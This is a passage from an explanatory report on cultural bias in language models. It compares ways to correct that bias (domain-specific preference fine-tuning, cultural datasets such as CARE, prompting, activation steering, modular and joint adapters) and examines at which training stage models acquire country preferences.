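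On their account, preference optimisation already works this way, although developers describe it differently. An annotator who compares two answers usually judges how helpful or harmless each one is in that situation, not which would make her own life better. Her judgments are a reasonable guide to similar situations but probably not to very different ones. This is a strong reason to collect medical judgments for a medical system, since people who rate everyday chat may never have thought about how to deliver a diagnosis.

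The paper also supports choosing annotators carefully. If a developer gives every annotator equal weight and most of them don't notice an insult to a minority, the model will learn to overlook it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people an error would hurt most, who also tend to know more about the harm. For a medical chatbot, that would mean asking patients and their relatives as well as doctors. Where groups disagree and neither group's system would harm outsiders, each group can run its own.

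However, this argument doesn't require separate weights for each role, because one model could follow different standards in different settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe such a model as several narrow solutions stitched together, which they think may be enough for systems with a limited scope. For a general assistant, they propose the broader ideal of a good assistant who doesn't presume to know what a person values and who respects other people's interests. The paper therefore supports a correction for a clinic's chatbot much more directly than a set of corrections for the general chatbots most people use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also call for everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and a company that hires five doctors to rate answers has not done that.

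*Societal and technological progress* (2025) is by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity. They assume that disagreement about ethics will last, and reject the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities keep their different norms, and conventions, courts and habits of compromise hold them together. For Leibo and colleagues, an AI system fails when it breaks the norms of the setting it is in.

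Leibo and colleagues give the example of a comedy-writing assistant, which can risk a mildly offensive joke, and a technical support assistant, which can't. Developers who want one system to do both jobs have to design it for the less forgiving setting, so it becomes bland everywhere. They think this would happen even if the system had all the abilities both jobs need. An earlier, longer work from the same group, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), adds that norms often fit local conditions and may solve recurring local problems. This suggests that a model that replaces them with foreign norms could take away something useful.

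Leibo and colleagues favour specialised systems and want communities to shape the norms of the systems they use. They are less committed to fine-tuning. They suggest that developers could branch specialised versions from a shared base model while its provider maintained basic safety limits, but they present this as one possibility. They also want systems to receive far more information about the place, the people and the occasion, which may need no further training. And they want systems to keep learning from feedback, which a one-off correction doesn't allow.

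This paper's point about blandness is weaker when the context identifies the model's setting. If the context shows that the model is helping patients at a clinic in Lima, there is less reason for it to give cautious, generic answers. Neither this paper nor *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* tests a corrected model, so neither shows whether corrections work.

### A correction from start to finish

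Suppose a clinic in Lima offers a chatbot that helps patients prepare for appointments. Bui and colleagues cite workshops with citizens and health professionals across Latin America. The organisers concluded that health chatbots like this one should take account of the family as a decision-making unit.

The staff first have to find where the model's answers fail. They write 200 questions that patients or relatives might ask, such as "My mother has cancer. How do we tell her?", and collect the model's answers. The model might usually advise telling only the mother and letting her decide who else may know. The staff then ask the questions again and mention Peru. If the answers improve, the model has the relevant knowledge but defaults to another culture's norms, and a sentence in the system prompt may be enough to correct it.

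Prompts don't always work, though. *Transforming Tuberculosis Care* (2025) reports that a chatbot for tuberculosis care still occasionally gave inaccurate or unempathetic answers after its developers tried combining their prompts into one and dividing them among several agents. If the clinic has the same problem, it has a reason to train the model.

It then needs local judgments, so the staff generate several answers to each question and ask doctors, nurses, patients and relatives to rank them. The instructions have to separate what should stay the same everywhere, such as the dose of a drug, from what may vary, such as who is in the room when the doctor explains it. Families in Lima will also disagree with each other, and some patients will have good reason to hide an illness from a relative, so the best answer may be to ask the patient how much she wants her family involved.

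The staff pair the best answer to each question with the worst and train an adapter by direct preference optimisation. For each pair, the training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × (change for the better answer − change for the worse answer))

Each "change" is how much the answer's log-probability has moved from its value in the original model. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the new model stays to the original. Before training, both changes are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the better answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the worse one's by 3. With β at 0.1, σ becomes 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss can fall just because the worse answer has become less likely, which helps explain why the method teaches a model few new facts.

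Finally, the clinic tests the new version on questions it kept out of training, with raters who took no part in the earlier steps. It should also ask the chatbot about subjects the correction wasn't meant to affect. If a woman asks about taking a job abroad and the chatbot now tells her to get her parents' permission, the correction has caused spillover. The clinic would have to repeat much of this work whenever it moved to a new base model.

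### Corrections aimed at a culture

Most published corrections target a culture rather than a subject. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) lists ten datasets for cultural fine-tuning, including its own, and none is limited to a professional subject such as medicine or law. *AlignCultura* (2026) calls earlier work piecemeal, partly because that work often targets specific cultural groups. Most of the experiments are about countries and languages, although the philosophical case for domain correction is mainly about roles and uses.

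Li and colleagues introduced an early example, CultureLLM, in 2024. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, its developers generated variations on seed questions from the World Values Survey and used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate adapter for each culture. In one of the Chinese examples, the question is whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life, and the target answer is "2", for "agree". A model could learn to choose the right number without changing the advice it gives about parents.

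Czolgowski and Iyasele also mention a finding that the norms in the training texts mattered more than the language they were written in. A model trained on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text reflecting Western norms.

CARE is a better test because it uses written answers and native speakers' judgments of them. It contains 3,490 questions and 31,700 responses about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with some about other places. Guo and colleagues took many of the questions from existing datasets, including the Chinese, Japanese and Arabic parts of Aya. They judged about 11% of those Aya examples to be about culture, a far smaller share than Sahu and colleagues found with a broader definition.

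Existing datasets had few questions about manners and everyday life, so native speakers who had lived abroad wrote more. They searched social media for phrases like "culture shock" to find things that locals take for granted. Native speakers then ranked up to nine models' answers to each question and rated them from 1 to 10 for cultural fit. The researchers used the highest- and lowest-rated answers as training pairs and kept 150 questions per culture for testing.

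They trained four small models from 2024 and had GPT-4o score the results from 1 to 10. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers. Each cell in the table gives the original model's score, its score after training on CARE and, in brackets, its best score after training on a general preference dataset. Both kinds of training in the table used direct preference optimisation.

| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
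|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 → 5.85 (5.77) | 6.49 → 6.90 (6.38) | 5.09 → 5.28 (5.06) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 → 5.06 (4.88) | 7.29 → 7.61 (7.55) | 3.78 → 3.98 (3.80) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 → 3.87 (3.88) | 3.78 → 4.89 (4.16) | 2.63 → 3.11 (2.67) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 → 2.39 (2.22) | 3.53 → 3.61 (3.69) | 2.34 → 2.35 (2.22) |

CARE improved the score in all twelve cases and beat every general dataset in ten, though often by very little. Guo and colleagues write that the general datasets were 3 to 17 times larger than CARE. That is true of the translated datasets in Arabic (about 2,000 pairs against CARE's 644) and Japanese (12,900 against 757), but in Chinese the largest general dataset had about 2,000 pairs against CARE's 1,513.

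The preferences in the translated datasets also came from AI models or from assumptions about which model was better. Their lower scores could be due to this, or to clumsy translation, as much as to a lack of cultural content. HelpSteer3 is a fairer comparison because its Chinese examples come from people writing and judging in Chinese. It has 1,100 Chinese pairs, somewhat fewer than CARE. CARE scored at least 0.6 points higher on three of the four models and slightly lower on Mistral. This is reasonably good evidence that cultural judgments add something that general ones don't.

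When Guo and colleagues prompted the original models to answer as a native person familiar with the culture, the models beat the versions trained on CARE in three of the twelve cases. The prompt raised Qwen's Chinese score from 7.29 to 7.94 but lowered Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07, so a developer would need to test it before relying on it.

The training method made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning on CARE's own reference answers lowered the score in seven of the twelve cases, and Qwen's Chinese score fell to 5.40. A clinic that collected excellent answers from its doctors and trained its chatbot directly on them could make the chatbot worse.

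The results were poor where the model seemed to lack the relevant knowledge. Mistral's score on Chinese "entities", such as local foods and places, fell from 3.03 to 2.43, and its score on Chinese proverbs, slang and language fell from 2.43 to 2.20. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation strengthens models that are already strong but can't fix the gaps in weak ones. This is probably too simple, because Llama made the largest gain in the study, 29%, in Chinese, where it had started almost as low as Mistral.

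The Japanese experiment is more convincing on this point. It used Swallow, a set of models that other researchers had made by training Llama, Gemma and Mistral further on Japanese text and instructions. The original Llama scored 2.63, or 3.11 after CARE. Its Swallow version scored 5.69, and adding CARE raised this to 6.01. Swallow is also a culture-specific correction, since it leaves the general model unchanged, but its success came from a large amount of Japanese text rather than a few hundred judgments. On this evidence, the supporters of curation are right that some models need more text first.

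CARE also leaves out highly sensitive topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, because people's answers would differ too much. One question in its "opinion" category is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. The native raters agreed closely with each other, but they might not have agreed as closely on divorce or religion. The gains therefore come more from better knowledge of customs and a better sense of what to say than from a change in contested values.

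Larger models needed less correction. GPT-4o scored above 8 in all three languages without any training on CARE, although it was judging its own answers. DeepSeek-V3, which was not the judge, scored about as high or higher. The models of late 2026 may therefore not gain as much as Llama 3.1 8B did.

The training took very little compute. The researchers went through the 1,513 Chinese pairs three times in batches of 128, or about 36 updates of the model's weights. They used at most eight graphics cards, so each run probably took a few hours or less, even though they trained all the weights and not just an adapter. Collecting the judgments cost more money. If each rating took a minute, 31,700 of them would take about 530 hours, or $9,500 at the $18 an hour that the Chinese and Arabic raters earned. A hospital could afford that, but specialist doctors would charge far more.

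### What makes a fine-tuning dataset work

A correction can also be improved in ways other than collecting more judgments. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, looked for properties of the training text that predict success. They collected 9 to 13 datasets each in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, ranging from exam questions to news and social media, and fine-tuned 160 versions of three small models. They measured ten properties of each dataset, such as the range of vocabulary and how similar the examples were in meaning. They used principal component analysis to combine related measures into a few summary scores, then compared these scores with the models' results on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms.

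The properties that correlated with success differed between models. Some correlations were as high as 0.85, but there were only nine Arabic datasets. With so few, a correlation stronger than about 0.67 in either direction turns up by chance one time in 20, and the researchers calculated many correlations.

In a more informative experiment, in Arabic, three models were trained separately on about 2,000 examples that were high on a property, 2,000 that were low and 2,000 chosen at random, all from datasets with extreme scores. The sets with the most varied vocabulary and style beat the random ones on average for all three models. Choosing examples with the densest meaning helped the Llama model slightly and made the Mistral and DeepSeek models worse. For the clinic in Lima, this is a modest reason to collect questions in patients' own words instead of having one employee write them all.

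### Corrections aimed at a subject

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) moves partway from correcting models by culture to correcting them by subject. It generates separate training data for each task, such as the particular questions a test asks about a culture, but then pools the tasks and trains one adapter per culture. A router picks an adapter for each request or uses none, so a nurse and a novelist in the same country would still get the same correction.

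Two projects from 2026, both on mental health in Africa, come closer to what supporters of domain correction have in mind. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) is a pilot study that checked whether models referred people who mentioned self-harm and avoided giving a diagnosis, and asked people to rate how culturally appropriate the output was. It reports that training on local data worked better than earlier approaches, which often missed local expressions. However, results also improved with model size, and the small model Phi-3-mini handled referrals correctly only 82% of the time, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a real clinic. The study is also more about understanding Pidgin than about cultural preference.

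The second project, *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), is about values. Its researchers rewrote therapy conversations to reflect Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that understands people through their relationships with others. Three psychologists from South African universities rated samples of this training data. They liked the Ubuntu ideas and proverbs but gave lower ratings to the parts that used scripture and faith, which the researchers attributed to professional norms. Patients who pray about their depression might have rated those parts much higher, so local experts can't always speak for local people.

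There are probably other such projects, but comparable tests in law, education and hiring are harder to find. In a convincing test, local people would score the same model's advice before and after a correction. Suitable scales already exist. *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026), for example, uses a five-point scale to rate how well mental health advice fits local norms.

Expert judgment is also hard to collect and less stable than supporters tend to assume. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), researchers asked doctors, mostly from American academic medical centres, for about an hour of unpaid time each, which limited how many they could recruit. The study's ranking of the values behind clinical decisions changed when doctors relabelled which values were at stake in the cases.

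Experts may not agree that medical answers should vary by language. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers should be the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with it. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country wanted the answers to vary. Among medical professionals, 57% did in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Of these three shares, only the German one differed significantly from an even split.

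Some of this disagreement may come from the question itself, which had no good option for a doctor who thinks that drug doses should stay the same but family involvement should vary. Bui and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet separates these two kinds of medical question, and that no study has tested whether patients do better with adapted answers. For now, the clinic in Lima would have to decide which of its chatbot's answers to adapt.

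## The case for one model that adapts to context

The clinic in Lima may not need its own version of the model. If a general model has already learned how families in Peru, Germany and Nigeria tend to handle a serious diagnosis, it only has to identify which of them it is advising. Supporters of this view think developers don't have to choose between rebalancing the general model and correcting it separately for each use or population. They would train one model on many cultures and have it use context to determine which one applies.

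A single model would also suit people who don't fit neatly into one population. A Peruvian nurse who works in Hamburg might ask about a Turkish patient in the morning and her own mother in the evening. With separate national versions, somebody would have to choose one for her.

In the formula introduced earlier, the context should determine P(culture | request), while training should make P(answer | culture, request) good for every culture. Developers can attempt this with methods ranging from adding a sentence to the prompt to training the model further.

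### Naming the culture in the prompt

The simplest method is to name the culture in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Tao and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which they later extended to GPT-4o. They gave survey questions to five successive GPT models, placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and measured the distance to each country's real position. Then they repeated the questions, telling the model to answer as someone from that country. In the later models, this brought the answers closer to the real ones for 71–81% of countries and territories. That is a good result for a one-sentence instruction, but for the other 19–29% it made no difference or made the match worse.

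Those models are now old, but *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on open models and again found that naming the country reduced the distance for many countries. It also used a program called DSPy to search for better wordings, which reduced the distance further in several settings. This second result needs some caution because Nguyen and Ahmad found that a change of tone alone can move some models a long way on the same map. A program that searches for wordings that shorten the distance might therefore find one that does so by chance, without improving how well the model represents the country.

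Prompting is also unreliable outside surveys. In Guo and colleagues' tests with written answers, a similar prompt improved Qwen's results in Chinese but worsened Gemma's in Arabic.

### Steering the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers before choosing the next word. Steering changes these numbers while the model is running and leaves its weights alone. A researcher might run a few hundred questions that mention Turkey, run the same questions without the mention, and subtract the second set's average activations from the first's. The result, v, is a direction that roughly corresponds to "this is about Turkey". For later requests, the researcher adds a multiple of it at one of the layers:

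new activation = old activation + α × v

A larger α pushes the answer harder towards Turkey, and one that is too large produces nonsense.

Veselovsky and colleagues, who ran the pumpkin test, found a direction of this kind that worked across the non-English languages they tried. They also report that naming a country in the prompt made answers less varied and more stereotyped, while steering kept more variety.

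Steering can only bring out what the model has learned, and *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often that is enough. Its 304 finance questions each have one right answer under Islamic rules and another under Western ones. If a borrower pays late, for example, the Islamic standard calls for a penalty that goes to charity, while the American rule allows late fees and interest. Each question had four options, a right one and a wrong one for each system. Some models chose the right Western answer until the prompt hinted at Islam, and then switched to the wrong Islamic one.

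To find where the switch happened, the researchers copied activations in eight open models from a run without the hint into a run with it, one layer at a time. Copying from the early layers had no effect. Copying from later layers restored the right Western answer in 59–100% of cases, starting at a point 55% to 84% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

They also estimated which answer each layer favoured. In six of the models, earlier layers favoured the right Islamic answer over the wrong one, but later layers reversed this. Steering might recover the right answer in those models. In the other two, both from Google's Gemma 3 family, no layer favoured the right Islamic answer, so steering towards Islamic finance would probably just produce more wrong answers. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that these models need more training data on the subject rather than steering, although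 they didn't test steering itself.

Steering also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A clinic that rents a commercial model doesn't usually have this.

### Choosing among adapters or community models

A developer can also keep the general model and attach specialised parts to it. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, for example, uses a router to choose among adapters.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses small separate models in place of adapters. Each of these "community models" learns from text by or about a particular group. When a user asks a question, such as who should hear a cancer diagnosis first, a large general model works with the community models in one of three ways. In the "Overton" mode, named after the range of views a society considers reasonable, several community models comment and the general model summarises them. In the "steerable" mode, the general model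 picks the comment that best fits the user and bases its answer on it. In the "distributional" mode, the system combines the models' probabilities for each next word, so its answers reflect the spread of opinion across the groups.

The distributional mode is close to a literal version of the formula above. It makes each culture's weight explicit and therefore easier to debate, although averaging opposed norms has its own problems. The Overton mode avoids choosing a culture, but a summary of how five communities handle bad news would suit a medical student better than a frightened daughter. The steerable mode would suit the daughter, provided the system picks the right community.

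The design lets a community add its own model without anyone retraining the others, and the large model can be a commercial one whose weights are secret. It takes more computation, because the system also has to run the small models. Six community models with 7 billion parameters each would add 42 billion parameters, about a tenth of the size of a general model with 400 billion. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) applies the idea to medicine and compares a system built around roles with *Modular Pluralism* and with a simpler design that sends each question to one community model.

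### Training on all cultures together

The last method trains one model on many cultures, with the culture stated in each example. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compared this directly with training a separate version for each culture.

The CultureSPA method uses no new cultural data. The researchers had Llama 3 8B write about 13,000 survey-style questions, starting from 260 in the World Values Survey. The model answered each question first with no culture mentioned, then as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept the roughly 62,000 answers that changed when they named a country, assuming these were the most typical of that country. The answers changed very little when they told the model to be American, as one would expect if it already leaned American.

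They then trained one adapter on all the answers and, for comparison, 18 adapters that each used one country's answers. The scores below measure how closely the model's survey answers match the most common answer in each country, with 100 being a perfect match.

| Llama 3 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No country named | 62.29 |
| Country named, no training | 66.22 |
| Country named, separate adapter for each country | 66.75 |
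| Country named, one joint adapter | 67.29 |
| Country named with a more elaborate prompt, no training | 67.50 |

Joint training scored about half a point higher. It also scored higher when the researchers used 40%, 60% or 80% of the data, but with 20% the separate adapters did better, 66.19 to 65.52. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model learns more about each culture by seeing how it relates to the others. The joint adapter may also have benefited from training on about 18 times as many examples as the average separate one, which gave it much more training in answering surveys. Even if the scores were tied, the joint adapter would be more practical, since a developer would maintain one adapter instead of 18.

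However, the training added little beyond prompting. Naming the country in the prompt raised the score by almost four points, and joint training added one more. The elaborate prompt, which asked the model to think about how the country's culture relates to others, did slightly better without any training. The highest score, 69.11, came from joint training with this prompt and a few real survey answers from the country. Mistral 7B gained more from the training, rising from 61.7 to 65.6.

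CultureSPA also depends on how well the model already represents each country's views. If Llama represents Ethiopians' views poorly, the training will reinforce the errors. Ethiopia's score did fall, from 61.92 to 60.47, though scores rose in 14 of the 18 countries.

### Tiny Aya's global and regional versions

In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) describe a global version of Cohere's Tiny Aya model and three regional ones: Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Asia-Pacific and Europe. To make the regional versions, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on different mixes of languages, then merged the resulting weights with those of a global model. They merged the weights because regional training alone could make the model less safe and worse at following instructions.

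The regional versions were better at translating from English into their own regions' languages. On ChrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the average gain ranged from 1.7 points in Africa to 5.5 in South Asia.

They did not do consistently better on local norms. The table shows accuracy on NormAd, the test of social norms, with each story written in an official language of the country it is about.

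| Region | Global version | Version meant for the region | Best of the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 64.7% | 66.2% (Earth) | 66.3% (Fire) |
| West Asia | 67.4% | 66.4% (Earth) | 69.3% (Water) |
| South Asia | 69.1% | 67.8% (Fire) | 70.5% (Earth) |
| Asia-Pacific | 73.8% | 73.4% (Water) | 75.4% (Earth) |
| Europe | 72.3% | 72.0% (Water) | 75.0% (Fire) |

The regional version beat the global one only in Africa, and in every region a version meant for a different region scored best. With the stories in English, the regional versions beat the global one in four of the five regions, most clearly in South Asia (73.4% against 69.0%). The ranking of the versions changes so much with the test language that many of these differences are probably noise.

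The most likely explanation is that regional training mainly taught the model to write the region's languages better. A developer who cared only about norms would lose little by using the global version. But Tiny Aya is a very small model, and the regional data contained a lot of translated and machine-written text, so a version trained on more local writing might do better.

### Guessing the culture from the language

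NormAd names the country in each question, and CultureSPA names it in each prompt. But users often don't say where they are from, so a model that adapts to context has to infer the country, and the obvious clue is the language they write in.

Using language as a proxy for culture works fairly well for Japanese and badly for Spanish, Arabic, French or English. Cohere made no Tiny Aya version for the Americas, partly because its data and tools couldn't reliably distinguish regional varieties, such as Brazilian and European Portuguese. For the NormAd test, Salamanca and colleagues had to choose one language per country. They picked Zulu for South Africa, Malay for Singapore and Irish for Ireland, where most people would ask a chatbot for advice in English.

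Some tests avoid the problem. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, which compares the effect of the prompt's language with that of a stated nationality, deliberately favours countries whose main language is not widely spoken elsewhere. This makes the experiment cleaner but leaves out the users whose culture a model is most likely to get wrong, such as Portuguese speakers in Mozambique.

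A model may also represent a culture less accurately in that culture's own language. In early tests, Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3 matched Chinese survey answers less closely when prompted in Chinese than in English, probably because its Chinese was weaker.

Even when a model's answers change with the language, the change can be shallow. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, including stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations. They used other AI systems to pick out culturally specific details, such as the Latin Quarter in a French story or an abacus in a Chinese one, and to rate how relevant each was to the three language communities. On average, the details were rated most relevant to the community whose language the model was writing in, which looks like good cultural adaptation.

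The researchers then trained a simple classifier to guess which language a detail came from. It was right 99% of the time with the original wording and 72% after they translated the details into English. When they also replaced names with a placeholder, accuracy fell to 56%. Random guessing would score 33%, so wording and names accounted for about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

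This test is somewhat harsh, because names and places are part of a culture. A story set in Beijing is more Chinese than one set in Boston. But names are the easiest part to change, and a model could turn Lily into Li Na while keeping an American plot. The classifier was given only isolated details, so we can't tell from the audit how often that happens. Only 6.6% of the stories and news reports contained any details that the system counted, and the three languages are among those with the most text online. Feng and colleagues also treat each language as a single context, so a story about the Latin Quarter would count as a success even for a French speaker in Dakar.

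### Guessing from names, places and beliefs

People give other clues, often without meaning to. Elbadry and colleagues tested 50 of them by adding a short phrase to their finance questions. The table shows how much some of these clues changed the share of answers that followed Islamic rules, averaged over 12 models, in English.

| Added to the question | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A request for a Shariah-compliant option | +66 |
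| A statement that the user is Muslim | +49 |
| A mention of Ramadan fasting or religious giving | +30 |
| Living in Riyadh | +24 |
| Living in Cairo | +16 |
| A name such as Abdullah | +13 |
| Living in Kuala Lumpur | +9 |
| An Arab Christian name such as Boutros | +5 |
| An Arab name such as Khaled or Tarek | +4 |
| Living in London | −3 |
| A statement that the user is secular | −11 |

Names had fairly small effects, which is reassuring because a name is weak evidence of what kind of loan someone wants. The researchers argue from the result for Boutros that models treat Arab ethnicity as a sign of Islamic preferences. The evidence is thin, because the shift for Boutros was almost the same as for Khaled and Tarek, and the researchers describe those two names as causing no shift.

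The models' response to location is more worrying. Islamic banks have about 33% of the market in Malaysia and 5% in Egypt, yet living in Cairo changed the models' answers more than living in Kuala Lumpur did. The models seem to have responded more to a place's association with the Arab world than to how people there bank.

Identifying the user's culture correctly also helps little if the model doesn't know the rules. When the user asked for a Shariah-compliant option, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 14B chose an Islamic answer about 97% of the time, but 57% and 66% of those answers were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two Islamic options. The researchers had written the wrong options to sound authoritative, so error rates in ordinary conversation may be different. Still, a user who mentions her religion to one of these models could get worse advice than one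 who doesn't. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were wrong in only 6–11% of their Islamic answers.

### Users who do not want their country's default

Even a correct guess about where someone lives may not reveal what they want. When Elbadry and colleagues described a user in the Gulf as secular or Christian, or gave the user a Western name, the models still shifted mildly towards Islamic answers. Conventional banks are legal in Saudi Arabia and have about a quarter of the market, so a secular customer in Riyadh can reasonably expect advice about them.

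What users say about themselves should clearly outweigh what the model infers from their location. When they say nothing, the model could ask, but asking about someone's religion before answering a question about a loan is intrusive. It could instead give the rules for both banking systems and let the user choose, but this approach would be impractical for a wedding toast that might suit any of 200 countries. Developers could also let users record their preferences once on a settings page, although many people would never open it.

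## At which stage of training the skew appears

The stage at which a model picks up a skew affects who can remove it and how much that costs. If the skew comes from pretraining, there is a good case for changing the corpus, the text the model learns from. Only the developer can do this, and users see no benefit until the next general model is released. If the skew comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or preference optimisation, the developer can keep the pretrained model and replace a much smaller set of examples. This is far cheaper, but it is still data curation because it changes the general model for every use.

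Supporters of domain correction can make their case whichever stage the skew comes from, since the clinic in Lima has to start from a finished model anyway. But if the skew formed over months of pretraining, a few hundred local judgments may not shift it. Supporters of a single adaptable model have to assume that pretraining supplied the knowledge that context is meant to bring out.

Researchers disagree about which stage matters most. Two groups even reached opposite conclusions after testing the same model, OLMo-2-7B.

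### The countries that finished models choose

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues argue that the skew arises in later training. They had GPT-5.1 draft 1,320 questions, 20 on each of 66 subjects from etiquette to employment, and removed repetitions and accidental mentions of places. With translations, they had 31,680 questions in 24 languages. They asked all of them to three closed commercial models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and five open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Command R). GPT-4o mini then listed the countries mentioned in each answer. In a manual check of 264 answers, its lists were right 98% of the time.

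The models mostly chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. The rate ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Command R's rate is low partly because it named no place in 15% of its answers.

Choosing such a country isn't obviously a skew, since someone who asks in Greek about everyday meals probably wants to hear about Greece or Cyprus. This choice works less well for languages with many home countries. Brazil received about 80% of the home-country references in Portuguese, so a user in Mozambique would still mostly hear about other countries.

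The models' mentions of other countries were concentrated on Japan and the United States. Even in English, they mentioned Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times to 2,028).

The paper's title overstates the finding by describing all language models as obsessed with Japanese culture. Excluding home countries, Japan came first in five of the eight models. The United States came first in GPT-4o mini and Command R, and Gemini mentioned the two countries 1,493 times each. The ranking also varied by subject. The United States overtook Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan dropped to third or fourth on politics and history.

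### Country choices before and after fine-tuning

To find out when these preferences appear, the researchers compared the pretrained ("base") and final versions of eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They also tested four models from the OLMo family, whose developers also publish the SFT version. The table shows the results for these four models in the order base, SFT, final. Higher entropy means a more even spread.

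| Model | Entropy | Different countries | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 → 0.63 → 0.64 | 102 → 151 → 158 | 64 → 130 → 163 | 97 → 520 → 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 → 0.65 → 0.71 | 88 → 151 → 161 | 61 → 361 → 221 | 216 → 390 → 368 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.64 | 114 → 145 → 124 | 35 → 395 → 478 | 186 → 212 → 171 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.68 | 114 → 121 → 127 | 35 → 453 → 386 | 186 → 213 → 289 |

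The largest change came at SFT in all four models. OLMo-2-7B went from the equivalent of about 49 countries named equally often to about 24, assuming the researchers scaled entropy in the usual way, by the logarithm of the number of countries named. It named more countries after SFT, but most of them rarely.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data and that later stages largely preserve it. They report that entropy fell in every model, but in Gemma 2 9B it rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71. In OLMo-2-32B, training after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) restored half of the entropy lost during SFT.

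Their summary also treats Japan and the United States alike, although the two countries' counts look quite different across the eight pairs of models. Mentions of Japan rose in every pair, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the United States rose in four pairs and fell in the other four, including all three sizes of Qwen2.5. Their average rose only from 299 to 343, and that rise disappears after allowing for how often the base models failed to name a place. The United States was already the most-mentioned country in six of the eight base models. The preference for the United States therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, and that for Japan mostly from later training.

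The comparison covers only English, and the base and finished models got different prompts. To get usable answers from the base models, the researchers included four sample questions with answers, two of which named a country. They discarded any answer that repeated either country. The examples may have made the base models more likely to name less obvious places. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompt to three of the finished OLMo models. The United States and Japan still stood out, although the answers of the two smaller models depended more on the format.

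Another problem is that the Olmo 3 base model named no usable place for 608 of the 1,320 questions. But missing answers can't explain the change, because among usable answers alone, Japan rose from about 5 mentions per hundred to 32 after SFT, while the United States fell from 26 to 17.

The researchers didn't search the fine-tuning data for the source of the preference for Japan. Sahu and colleagues found that cultural content makes up a smaller share of Dolci, the SFT set for Olmo 3, than of pretraining data, so fairly few examples may have been enough to create the preference.

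Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) explain in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a model from the developers of Qwen, generated the SFT answers for the reasoning version, Olmo-3-7B-Think. Newer models from both developers strongly preferred Japan in the test with 24 languages, and Olmo 3 may have picked up the same preference from these answers. The dataset is public, so anyone could check this by counting the countries in the answers.

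### Whether fine-tuning adds a preference or sharpens one

Fine-tuning makes a model's answers less varied on almost any subject, so some of the fall in entropy may have little to do with culture. A base model might give the United States as a quarter of its answers, with the rest spread across many other countries. If fine-tuning makes the most likely answer even more likely, the United States' share will grow even if no training example mentions the country.

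Karouzos and colleagues measured this narrowing in Olmo 3. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 kinds of task, from arithmetic to stories, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. In one version, SFT on answers from two teachers removed 62% of the base model's variety. The ordinary chat version, which had more varied SFT data, lost 38% in SFT and another 23 percentage points in preference optimisation, and ended up about as narrow as the first. A third set of models, which skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, kept 93%.

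The loss was especially large on prompts from the PRISM conversations, where the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety. On many tasks, both finished versions used more varied wording than the base model even though their meanings converged, so a reader could easily miss the loss.

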